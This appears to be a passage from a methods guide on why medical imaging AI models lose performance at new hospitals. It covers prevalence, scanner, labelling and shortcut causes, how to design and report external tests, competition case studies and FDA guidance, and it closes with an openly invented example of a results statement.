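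In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) named the kinds of dataset shift that most later work distinguishes. The table gives their terms in brackets. Shortcuts come last because they are a weakness in the model that a shift can expose.

| Cause | What differs at the new hospital | Scores affected | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease frequency (prevalence shift) | the share of patients who are ill | accuracy and the share of flagged scans that are right, but not AUC | recalculate both scores at one frequency |
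| Severity and mix of patients (population and manifestation shift) | how hard the cases are | any, including AUC | compare matched subgroups |
| Scanner and protocol (acquisition shift) | how the images look | often sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, sometimes AUC | re-set the cut-off, then compare scanners |
| Labelling rules (annotation shift) | what counts as a positive case | any | relabel a sample from both hospitals |
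| Shortcuts | a clue is missing or no longer goes with the disease | usually AUC | score the cases that lack the clue |

### Disease frequency

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 93% at two hospitals. At the first, 460 of 1,000 patients are ill. The model flags 308 of them and 38 healthy patients, so 89% of its positive calls are right. At the second, only 50 of 1,000 are ill. The model flags about 34 of them and 67 healthy patients, so only a third of its positive calls are right. But its accuracy rises from 81% to 92%, because the second hospital has more healthy patients and the model classifies them correctly more often than ill ones.

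AUC need not change when there are fewer diseased patients. There are fewer pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient to compare, but the share ranked in the right order stays the same as long as both groups contain the same kinds of patient as before.

Readers can test for this cause by using the sensitivity and specificity from the original test set to recalculate the other scores at the new hospital's disease frequency. For the neck fracture models, about 40% of flagged scans would have a fracture by this calculation, so frequency explains most of the fall from 93% to the 35% seen in Toronto.

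In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how changes in class frequency affect scores on 30 medical classification tasks. They tested each model on balanced classes and then on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy differed from the balanced-class score by up to 0.18, and the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right) differed by up to 0.46. The cut-offs they had tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best.

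Predicted probabilities need correcting too. If a model's probabilities were accurate where 46% of patients were ill, you can correct them for a place where 5% are ill by multiplying the predicted odds by the new odds of disease divided by the old, which is (0.05/0.95)/(0.46/0.54), or 0.062. A prediction of 50% then becomes about 6%. Godau and colleagues' own method needs only an estimate of the new frequency, and it reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25% compared with using the models unadjusted. It assumes that the disease and the images look the same in both places. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) still describes common development workflows as inadequate for handling this change in disease frequency.

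### A misplaced cut-off or a loss of separation

If a new scanner makes every image slightly sharper, a model may give every patient a higher score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the model flags many more healthy people at the old cut-off.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) found this fault in a breast cancer model. The researchers set the model's cut-off on one make of scanner and tested it on three others. AUC held up on all three, but on one of them, used in Hungary, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.295, where 1 is no better than guessing. The researchers then adjusted the scores to match the distribution on the original scanner, so that, for example, the 90th-percentile score on the new scanner took the value of the 90th-percentile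 score on the original. This raised the sum to 1.651 without any new labels, and 250 examinations were enough for the adjustment. The sum hardly changed on the other two scanners.

The Hungarian data were also the only set from outside the UK, so differences in the patients may have contributed to the problem. The adjustment makes the model flag the same share of patients at every clinic, which is wrong if one clinic has far more disease than another.

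A hospital with its own labelled scans can choose a new cut-off on half of them and measure performance on the other half, to avoid tuning to its test set. If sensitivity recovers at the specificity the hospital wants, the cut-off was the problem. If not, the model separates ill from healthy patients less well than before, and no cut-off will restore the old performance.

However, the AUC can fall without a loss of separation. When a hospital has two scanners and one of them raises all scores, the AUC over all its patients can fall even though the AUC for each scanner is unchanged. It is worth calculating the AUC for each scanner before concluding that the model needs retraining.

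### Severity and mix of patients

Suppose a model finds 95% of large tumours and 65% of small ones. If 80% of the tumours at its home hospital are large, its sensitivity there is 89%. At a screening clinic where 30% are large, it is 74%. The score drops only because a larger share of the clinic's tumours are small. Comparing the two sites separately for each tumour size would show this, and so would recalculating the home score with the clinic's mix of sizes.

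The choice of comparison group matters as much. CheXficient, one of the foundation models tested for leakage, was good at telling tuberculosis from normal X-rays, but not from pneumonia.

Matching works only for characteristics that someone recorded, and scores for small subgroups are imprecise. The disease may also look different in the new population, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. They warn that correcting for it requires strong assumptions.

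### Labelling rules

A model can lose points for a right answer if the new hospital defines the disease differently. If one in ten labels in an external set is wrong, even a perfect model will have an accuracy of only 90%. Labels taken from written reports are a common source of error. As Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out, a follow-up report may not repeat a finding that everyone knows about, and a program that extracts labels from it will record the patient as healthy.

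To check whether labelling differences explain the drop, the same experts should relabel a random sample from both hospitals by one written rule, without seeing the model's output or the original labels. If the gap between the hospitals' scores closes on the relabelled cases, the labels caused it. The sample should include cases the model appeared to get right, because relabelling only its apparent mistakes can raise its score but not lower it.

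### Two studies of shortcuts in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling program there also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

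A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure is misleading because the network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as for networks trained at each hospital separately. The combined figure was higher because it also included comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Mount Sinai had supplied 91% of the X-rays labelled as pneumonia but only 20% of the others, so ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

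Another network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. It relied partly on the metal markers that show left and right, though most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. To test whether such clues affected the pneumonia score, the researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

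| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on when the source hospital was a better predictor of the diagnosis. The lower scores in Indiana are less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.09.

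In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied an even stronger link between an image's source and its label. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from publications and websites and negative X-rays from a single older collection. They trained networks in the same way, on 408 positive images and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH, and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, although all the Spanish images, positive and negative, came from one region.

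The researchers then tested other explanations. Simpler models' scores dropped as much. Images in publications might show more obvious disease than images from people with a positive laboratory test, so the researchers relabelled the Spanish X-rays as positive only where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which makes a difference in labelling an unlikely cause.

They also swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the odds. These edits are stronger evidence than a heat map of "important" regions,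 because they show how the prediction changes when the clue changes.

A later study of COVID-19 X-rays, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used classifiers that each detect one possible clue. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

### Breast imaging studies from 2025 and 2026

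Shortcuts remain a problem for newer networks. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) trained two networks to recognise MRI slices that contain a tumour. In the first version of the training data, every tumour slice came from a collection at Duke University and every tumour-free slice from another collection, fastMRI. The second version added tumour slices from fastMRI and tumour-free slices from Duke. They tested the networks trained on each version on a third, multi-centre collection.

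| Training data | Network | External accuracy | Tumour slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source per class | WaveViT-Small | 50.5% | 99.9% |
| One source per class | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.7% | 99.5% |
| Both sources in each class | WaveViT-Small | 84.6% | 96.5% |
| Both sources in each class | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.8% | 99.7% |

When each class came from a single source, the networks labelled almost every slice as a tumour and correctly identified only about 1% and 6% of the tumour-free slices. Mixing the sources helped, although 84% of the tumour slices for training still came from Duke and 71% of the tumour-free slices from fastMRI. The source of the images may not explain the whole improvement, because mixing also made the training task more like the test. The tumour-free slices from fastMRI came from women without cancer, while those from Duke and the external test came from women with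 a tumour elsewhere in the scan.

The cause is much harder to find in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). Three models trained at Duke to tell malignant from benign masses on mammograms had AUCs 0.10, 0.19 and 0.08 lower at Emory University. The test sets had only 78 and 103 images. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the three drops are about 1.3, 2.5 and 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain the first and third.

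Moffett and colleagues look for every shift on Castro's list and find signs of each. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and 26% of its images showed cancer, compared with 46% at Duke. All of Emory's images came from one manufacturer's scanners, which produced only a fifth of Duke's. A single radiologist labelled the Duke images, while several labelled Emory's.

Some causes can still be narrowed down. The difference in cancer frequency doesn't explain a lower AUC. The cut-off was part of the problem for VGG-16, a standard network, since its sensitivity rose from 81% to 96% while its specificity fell from 83% to 43%. The models lost much more on a second task, describing the edge of the mass, where AUC fell by about 0.3. Labelling probably contributed to that drop, because radiologists often disagree about edges, whereas biopsies had settled which masses were malignant. One of the models,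 IAIA-BL, based its predictions almost entirely on the marked region around the mass, which rules out clues elsewhere in the image as a cause, but not differences in texture between scanners.

A third dataset, from the company iCAD, was not useful for studying malignancy because 447 of its 449 masses were malignant, and an AUC calculated from only two benign masses is nearly meaningless.

### An order for the tests

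The easiest tests come first, and each rules out an explanation that could make the next test's result harder to interpret. Judging a reported gain means running the tests on both models.

1. **Reweight for disease frequency.** Recalculate accuracy and the share of correct positive calls at the same frequency for both hospitals. If only these scores had dropped and the gap now closes, stop here.
2. **Re-set the cut-off** on part of the local data and measure on the rest. Give both models the same treatment, or the one with the luckier old cut-off will look better.
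3. **Compare matched subgroups**, such as patients of similar age with tumours of similar size. Compare scanners within one hospital as well, where the patients and labelling rules are more alike.
4. **Relabel a sample** from both hospitals by the same rule.
5. **Try to predict the hospital from the image.** Success is common and shows only that a shortcut is available. Check whether disease frequency differed between the hospitals in the training data, as it did in the pneumonia study, and whether the AUC within each hospital is lower than the AUC for all of them together. The classifier that used only file headers, described in the section on leakage, is a cheaper version of this test.

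Software can do some of this work without labels. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates disease frequency in the new data, resamples the old data to match it, and tests whether the images still differ. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified a change in disease frequency alone 95% of the time and a combination of changes 85% of the time. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, and the differences it finds between the images may not be what lowered the score.

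### Causes that cannot be separated

If a hospital uses one scanner, one labelling team and its own kind of patient, its data can't show which of these lowered the score, however many scans it provides. It helps to have data in which these factors vary separately, such as images from two scanners at one hospital or labels from two experts for the same images.

Even then, the separate effects may not add up to the total drop. Suppose a new scanner alone lowers a Dice score by 4 points, a new annotator alone by 3, and both together by 10. The scanner accounts for 4 points if it changes first and 7 if it changes second. A Shapley value averages each change's effect over all possible orders, which gives 5.5 points for the scanner and 4.5 for the annotator.

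Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied this to multiple sclerosis lesions in 53 patients from four centres, with seven annotators outlining each patient's lesions. When they changed the annotator, they attributed an average Dice loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to the images. When they changed the centre, they attributed 2.6% to annotation and 6.5% to the images. On average, they attributed the larger loss to the factor they expected, but individual results varied by more than the averages (± 8.9% for the 7.4%, for example). The method also hasn't yet been tested on drops with known causes, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it to divide up a single drop.

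### When the score doesn't drop

A model can be faulty even when its external score holds steady, for instance because it relies on a shortcut that also works at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model that used either as a clue to COVID-19 could keep part of its score without detecting the disease.

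The chest drains mentioned earlier are the clearest case. Suppose 60% of the collapsed-lung images at each of two hospitals show a drain, and a model detects the collapse in 95% of those images but only 50% of the others. Its sensitivity is 77% at both hospitals, so the external test looks like a success. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, the model would miss half of the patients with a collapsed lung. Scoring the images without drains separately would reveal the problem at either hospital.

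The external cases may also be easier. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on all available scans with unreliable labels could score higher on a set of clear examples that a doctor had picked and labelled by hand. If a new model has an AUC of 0.90 at both hospitals while an older one rises from 0.88 to 0.93, the external hospital's cases were probably easier. The new model's unchanged score then hides a loss in performance that is visible only by comparison with the older model.

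## Designing and reporting a test that can support a gain

When existing data can't show whether a new model is better, someone has to design a new test. Most of the decisions that make its result believable come before anyone runs a model. Suppose a company has a program that finds wrist fractures on X-rays and wants to show that version 2 beats version 1.

### The claim and the smallest gain that matters

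A testable claim specifies the two models, the patients, the measure and the smallest gain worth having. "Version 2 is more accurate" is too vague. The company might instead claim that, among adults who come to an emergency department with a wrist injury, version 2's sensitivity is more than 2 percentage points higher than version 1's and its specificity is less than 1.5 points lower. Emergency doctors should set both limits, because they deal with the missed fractures and the false alarms.

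The company could add claims about children or hairline fractures, but each would need enough patients of its own. With a Bonferroni correction, testing three claims instead of one takes about a third more cases per claim. If the claim is about a training method rather than two finished programs, the company also has to train each version several times.

### Hospitals and patients

The test data should come from several hospitals that supplied no training data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend that competitions hold out several datasets instead of part of one. Adding hospitals requires more contracts, privacy approvals and data transfers, but adding patients from a single hospital is not a substitute.

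Suppose the true gain varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 900 fracture patients and a disagreement rate of 10%, sampling patients adds a standard error of about 1 point. The estimated average gain across hospitals then has a standard error of 2.3 points if all the patients come from one hospital, 1.4 if they come from four and 1.2 if they come from twelve. With only one hospital, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many patients take part.

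Organisers can build a test set from consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible in a given period, or they can enrich it with extra diseased cases. If a quarter of wrist injuries are fractures, finding 900 fractures takes 3,600 consecutive patients. An enriched set in which half the patients have a fracture needs 1,800 patients, but the share of flagged scans that really show a fracture will no longer match a real clinic's. The extra cases may also be unusually clear or hard. In its 2022 guidance on detection software, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts enrichment and suggests reporting results for both an enriched set and consecutive cases. It does not accept choosing cases based on how well the program did on them.

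### Separating patients and fixing the sample size

Organisers should set the test patients aside before any resizing, normalisation or augmentation, and keep all of a patient's images in the same set. The leakage audit described earlier will then catch copies that can't be found by patient number. If a patient appears in both the training and test sets, removing the training images is usually better. Removing the test images would mostly exclude people with many scans, who tend to be sicker, and would make the test set less representative.

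By the sample-size formula for a paired comparison with a margin, a test needs about 870 fracture patients if the true gain is 5 points, the margin is 2 points and the disagreement rate is 10%. The disagreement rate is usually the least certain of these numbers. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of two models is right whenever their answers differ, so organisers can estimate the rate by counting those cases, without knowing which model is better. For a claim about sensitivity, they need to know only which scans show a fracture.

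Once the organisers have fixed the number of cases, they should collect that many and then stop. If they checked the result after each 20% of the cases and stopped at the first significant difference, the chance of declaring a false gain would rise from 5% to about 14%.

### Open or private test data

Organisers also have to decide who can see the test images and labels, and whether developers submit predictions or code.

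| | Open benchmark | Private set, predictions submitted | Private set, code submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the labels | yes | no | no |
| Developers can see the test images | yes | yes | no |
| Developers can train on the test labels | yes | no | no |
| Organisers can score the same models on new scans later | only with the developers' code | no | yes |
| Main cost | later models may have trained on it | developers could label the images by hand | computing, security and support |

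Anyone can find duplicates and wrong labels in an open benchmark, as outside researchers did with the brain tumour dataset on Kaggle. But developers will sooner or later train on an open benchmark, on purpose or by accident.

A private test set is much harder to tune a model to than a public one, but outsiders have to trust its labels. Organisers can reduce that problem by having independent experts relabel a random sample and publishing how often they disagree. A private set also becomes less representative of current scans as hospitals replace their scanners, and each reported score reveals a little about the hidden labels.

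The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection that began in 2020 with scans of COVID-19 patients, combines the two approaches. It publishes most of its scans and sequesters about a fifth. Outside developers can have models scored on the sequestered scans without receiving them. A sampling program assigns all of a patient's scans to either the open or the sequestered part and balances the two parts on characteristics such as age and sex. The same hospitals supply both parts, so the sequestered scans are a private test set, but not an external one, for a model trained on the open scans.

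### Reusing a private test set

New labelled scans are expensive, so organisers want to use a private set more than once. The FDA discourages this, but recommends five controls for companies that do it:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger pool that keeps growing.
- Retire scans made with outdated equipment or protocols.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used.
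- Keep everyone outside the assessment team, especially the developers, away from the data, and give them only summary results.
- Log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the results.

Random drawing works only if the pool is large. Two draws of 1,000 cases from a pool of 5,000 share about 200 cases, while two draws from a pool of 1,250 share about 800.

The FDA also asks companies to report results separately for reused and new cases, because a better score on the reused cases suggests tuning. With 200 reused cases, 800 new cases and an accuracy of 90%, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of 4.6 points. The comparison would reveal severe tuning but would probably miss a bias of one or two points.

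### Submitting predictions or code

Submitting predictions is easy for everyone, but the organisers can't tell whether the answers came from the model, from a person or from a different model for each kind of image.

If teams submit code, they never see the test images, and hospitals whose scans must not leave a secure network can take part. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports on FOMO25, a 2025 competition whose organisers ran every entry on a secure Danish cluster without general internet access. Each entry was a container, a package holding a program and all the software it needs. The organisers had to run the containers by hand, and teams typically waited about six hours from submission to score. The organisers also supplied a tool that let teams check their containers beforehand.

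Organisers who keep the code can also test old entries on new data. According to RSNA (2025), researchers ran 1,537 working algorithms from the society's 2023 mammography competition on 10,830 single-breast examinations that were separate from the training data. The performance of individual algorithms differed significantly between clinical sites and between makes of scanner. A single overall score would have hidden these differences.

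### Limiting submissions and running the final test once

Developers need feedback while they build a model. Organisers can score submissions freely on the public test set if they strictly limit scoring on the private one. FOMO25 allowed unlimited runs on its validation scans, and teams submitted 322 containers, but each team had only one run per task on the test scans. Organisers can also use a leaderboard such as the Ladder, which shows only clear improvements, during development.

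Generous feedback can still inflate test scores when the public and private cases come from the same hospitals. In FOMO25 both came from Denmark, while the labelled training scans came from India and the US. Teams could therefore choose the model versions that worked best in Denmark, and their test scores may be higher than they would be in a country where nobody had tried them.

Before the final run, the organisers should publish the analysis code, the two models' cut-offs and a rule for handling failures. FOMO25 gave an entry the worst possible score on any case where it returned no valid prediction. This stops a model from gaining by skipping hard scans, but it also heavily penalises small software faults. A team may rerun a program that crashed before producing any output, as long as the report mentions it, but not one whose score was disappointing, because that would be using the test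 set for tuning.

### CXR-LT 2026

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray competition that followed many of these steps. Teams trained models on 142,928 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection with labels taken from written reports. The first task was to recognise 30 findings on 1,400 test images whose labels radiologists had reviewed. The second task covered six findings with no training labels.

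The test images came from a subset of PadChest, so the organisers removed patients and studies that appeared in both the training and test data. During development, 23 teams made 2,475 submissions, about 108 each, and saw the scores. In the final phase, they could submit at most five sets of predictions and saw no scores. Even if a team's best entry counted, luck would be expected to raise the top score among five equally good models by 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 among 100. Requiring each team to name a single final entry would have removed this selection too.

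The labels were less secret than in a fully private test because researchers can obtain the subset, PadChest-GR, under a data use agreement. The test therefore relied partly on teams obeying the rule against using its labels, which was hard to enforce because teams submitted predictions.

**The winner's lead came almost entirely from a few rare findings.** The competition used mean average precision. For each finding, the scorer ranks the images from most to least suspicious, calculates at each image that has the finding what share of the images so far have it, and averages those shares. The final score is the mean over all findings, so a finding with one positive image counts as much as one with hundreds.

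The winner scored 0.585 and the runner-up 0.483. Five rare findings account for 10.0 points of that 10.2-point lead: emphysema, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema and pneumoperitoneum. On the other 25 findings, the winner led by 0.3 points on average and trailed on 13 of them.

For hydropneumothorax, the six teams scored 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008. These scores are consistent with only one test image showing the condition, which the winner ranked first, another team ranked sixth and the runner-up ranked around 77th. If so, that one X-ray would account for 3.3 points of the winner's lead.

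**The confidence intervals have the same weakness.** Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test images and left a finding out of the average when a sample had no positive image for it. A finding with only one positive image is left out of about 37% of samples. Leaving out hydropneumothorax lowers the winner's score to 0.571 and raises the runner-up's to 0.499, which shrinks the lead to 7.2 points. The published intervals, 0.540 to 0.621 and 0.473 to 0.543, therefore partly reflect which findings each sample's average included. A paired interval for the lead, reported with the number of positive images for each finding, would be much more informative.

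Dong and colleagues also compared the teams on 300 images sampled from the training data. The third-placed team scored highest on these, with 0.652 against the winner's 0.591. Because the teams could have trained on these images, the scores are not a valid test of the ranking.

### What the 79 external images show

Only the second task had an external set, which contained 79 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The organisers found 159 candidates by searching written reports, and two radiologists reviewed them all. The organisers kept 30 images on which both radiologists saw one of the six findings, and 49 on which the two disagreed and a third radiologist confirmed a finding.

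| Team | Average precision, Spain | Average precision, NIH | AUC, Spain | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| G | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

All three teams had higher average precision on the external images, but AUC fell for two of them. This is partly because average precision depends on how common a finding is. Bullae (air pockets in the lung) appear on 4.9% of the Spanish test images and 26.6% of the external ones, so random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.05 and 0.27, respectively. Chance also matters, since team A's rise of 0.078 is only about 1.2 standard errors, judging by the published intervals.

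Dong and colleagues suggest that the selection may have favoured clear, typical examples. That is possible, but two radiologists disagreed about 49 of the 79 images, so many can't have been obvious.

The three systems kept the same ranking on the external images, which came from another country and had lower resolution and a different mix of findings. This test can't show how many healthy people the systems would wrongly flag, because all 79 images have one of the six findings. The "negative" images for goitre, for instance, are X-rays with scoliosis, bullae or another target finding. The set also has too few images of some rare findings to support claims about each one, with three of infarction and one of osteopenia. Dong and colleagues call it an initial stress test. The first task, with the 10-point lead, had no external test.

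### FOMO25 and the source of a gain

A well-run test can show that one system beats another without showing why. Teams in FOMO25 pretrained a model on unlabelled brain MRI scans, then adapted it to three tasks with 21 to 200 labelled cases each: detecting infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked artery), outlining meningiomas (a type of brain tumour) and estimating age. One track limited all teams to the same 60,529 scans for pretraining, and the other allowed any data.

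Munk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of pretraining from the way each team adapted its model, because they received only finished programs. A higher score could also come from more tuning, better engineering or more computing power. One team came first in age estimation in both tracks, with an average error of 10.96 years in the restricted track and 6.80 years in the open one. Munk and colleagues link the lower error to large labelled datasets. On infarcts, the same team did worse in the open track, with an AUC of 0.625 compared with 0.782 in the restricted one.

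To attribute a gain to pretraining, organisers would have to adapt every pretrained model by the same procedure and include an identical network without pretraining. SSL3D, a competition held at the same time, came close. Its organisers adapted the models themselves, which was feasible only because they restricted teams to two network designs. This let them compare pretraining methods more fairly, but they learned nothing about methods that need a different network or adaptation procedure.

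Part of FOMO25's ranking method is worth copying. Munk and colleagues randomly swapped two teams' predictions, patient by patient, 100,000 times and counted how often the swapped results differed as much as the real ones. They then grouped teams into tiers instead of relying on exact places, so readers can see which neighbouring places the test can't separate.

Their rule for combining the three tasks is harder to interpret. They took the largest of the three p-values, so that a team would count as superior only if it did better on every task. Yet the winner of the restricted track was alone in the top tier even though its Dice score for meningiomas was 0.095 and the runner-up's was 0.261. The tests were two-sided, so a significantly worse result on one task may have counted as a significant difference. Reporting each task separately, with the direction of the difference, avoids this.

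### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Three reporting guidelines cover most studies of this kind. CLAIM, updated in 2024, is for AI in medical imaging. It covers how the data were divided, whether the parts are separate by patient or by hospital, and the uncertainty of the results. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It includes a justification of the sample size and confidence intervals for the main results and key subgroups. STARD-AI, from 2025, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It has 18 items that are new or modified from the older STARD checklist, including items on datasets and on fairness between groups of patients. All three govern reporting, so a study with 60 test patients can comply with them and still be too small to detect a realistic gain.

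In its 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities for a doctor, the FDA recommends reporting confidence intervals for all performance measures. It explains that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, although André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, the simulation study of interval methods described earlier, that the FDA requires companies to report them. The FDA also recommends testing a new program and the product it is compared with on the same cases if possible.

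A January 2025 draft covers AI-enabled devices in general. In it, the FDA recommends:

- confidence intervals for all performance estimates
- results for subgroups of patients, for each site and for different equipment
- test data that developers have had no access to, in general from sites that supplied no development data
- several test sites, with three or more in different parts of the US as an example.

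The draft is not yet final guidance. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its "B-list" of topics the agency will take up as resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the agency also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to evaluate them before they reach the market (FDA, 2026).

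### A results statement for an invented gain

The company with the wrist fracture program could report its result as follows. A reader can use the numbers to recompute the intervals, estimate the effect of selection and work out what the gain would mean at a hospital with a different share of fractures.

> The developers compared versions 1 and 2 on the same 3,600 adults, who came to four emergency departments with a wrist injury between January and June 2026. None of these hospitals had supplied training or tuning data, and a search for duplicates found no test image in the training data. The test included every eligible adult except 41 with incomplete X-rays. Two radiologists checked each patient for a fracture, using follow-up scans but without seeing the programs' results. A third decided the 130 cases on which they disagreed. In total, 900 patients (25%) had a fracture. The developers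 chose version 2 from 40 candidates, and set the cut-offs of both versions, using 1,200 patients from other hospitals. They published the analysis plan before the test and ran each version once. Version 2 returned no result for four patients, which counted as errors. Version 2 found 801 of the 900 fractures (89.0%, 95% interval 86.8 to 90.9) and version 1 found 756 (84.0%, 81.5 to 86.2). Version 2 found 68 that version 1 missed, and version 1 found 23 that version 2 missed. The gain in sensitivity is 5.0 points (2.9 to 7.1), above the 2-point margin set in advance. Of the 2,700 patients without a fracture, version 2 cleared 2,424 (89.8%) and version 1 cleared 2,430 (90.0%). Version 2 cleared 51 that version 1 did not, and version 1 cleared 57 that version 2 did not. The change in specificity is −0.2 points (−1.0 to 0.5), within the permitted loss of 1.5 points. Per 1,000 patients like these,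 version 2 would find 12 or 13 more fractures and raise about 2 more false alarms.

| Hospital | Fractures | Found by version 1 | Found by version 2 | Found only by version 2 / only by version 1 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 252 | 270 | 24 / 6 | 6.0 (2.5 to 9.5) |
| B | 250 | 212 | 225 | 19 / 6 | 5.2 (1.3 to 9.1) |
| C | 200 | 170 | 181 | 16 / 5 | 5.5 (1.1 to 9.9) |
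| D | 150 | 122 | 125 | 9 / 6 | 2.0 (−3.1 to 7.1) |

> Hospital D had too few fractures to show whether the gain is smaller there. The overall interval reflects uncertainty from sampling patients at these four hospitals, and the gain could vary more elsewhere. The result applies to the two finished programs. The developers did not test whether retraining them would give the same gain.
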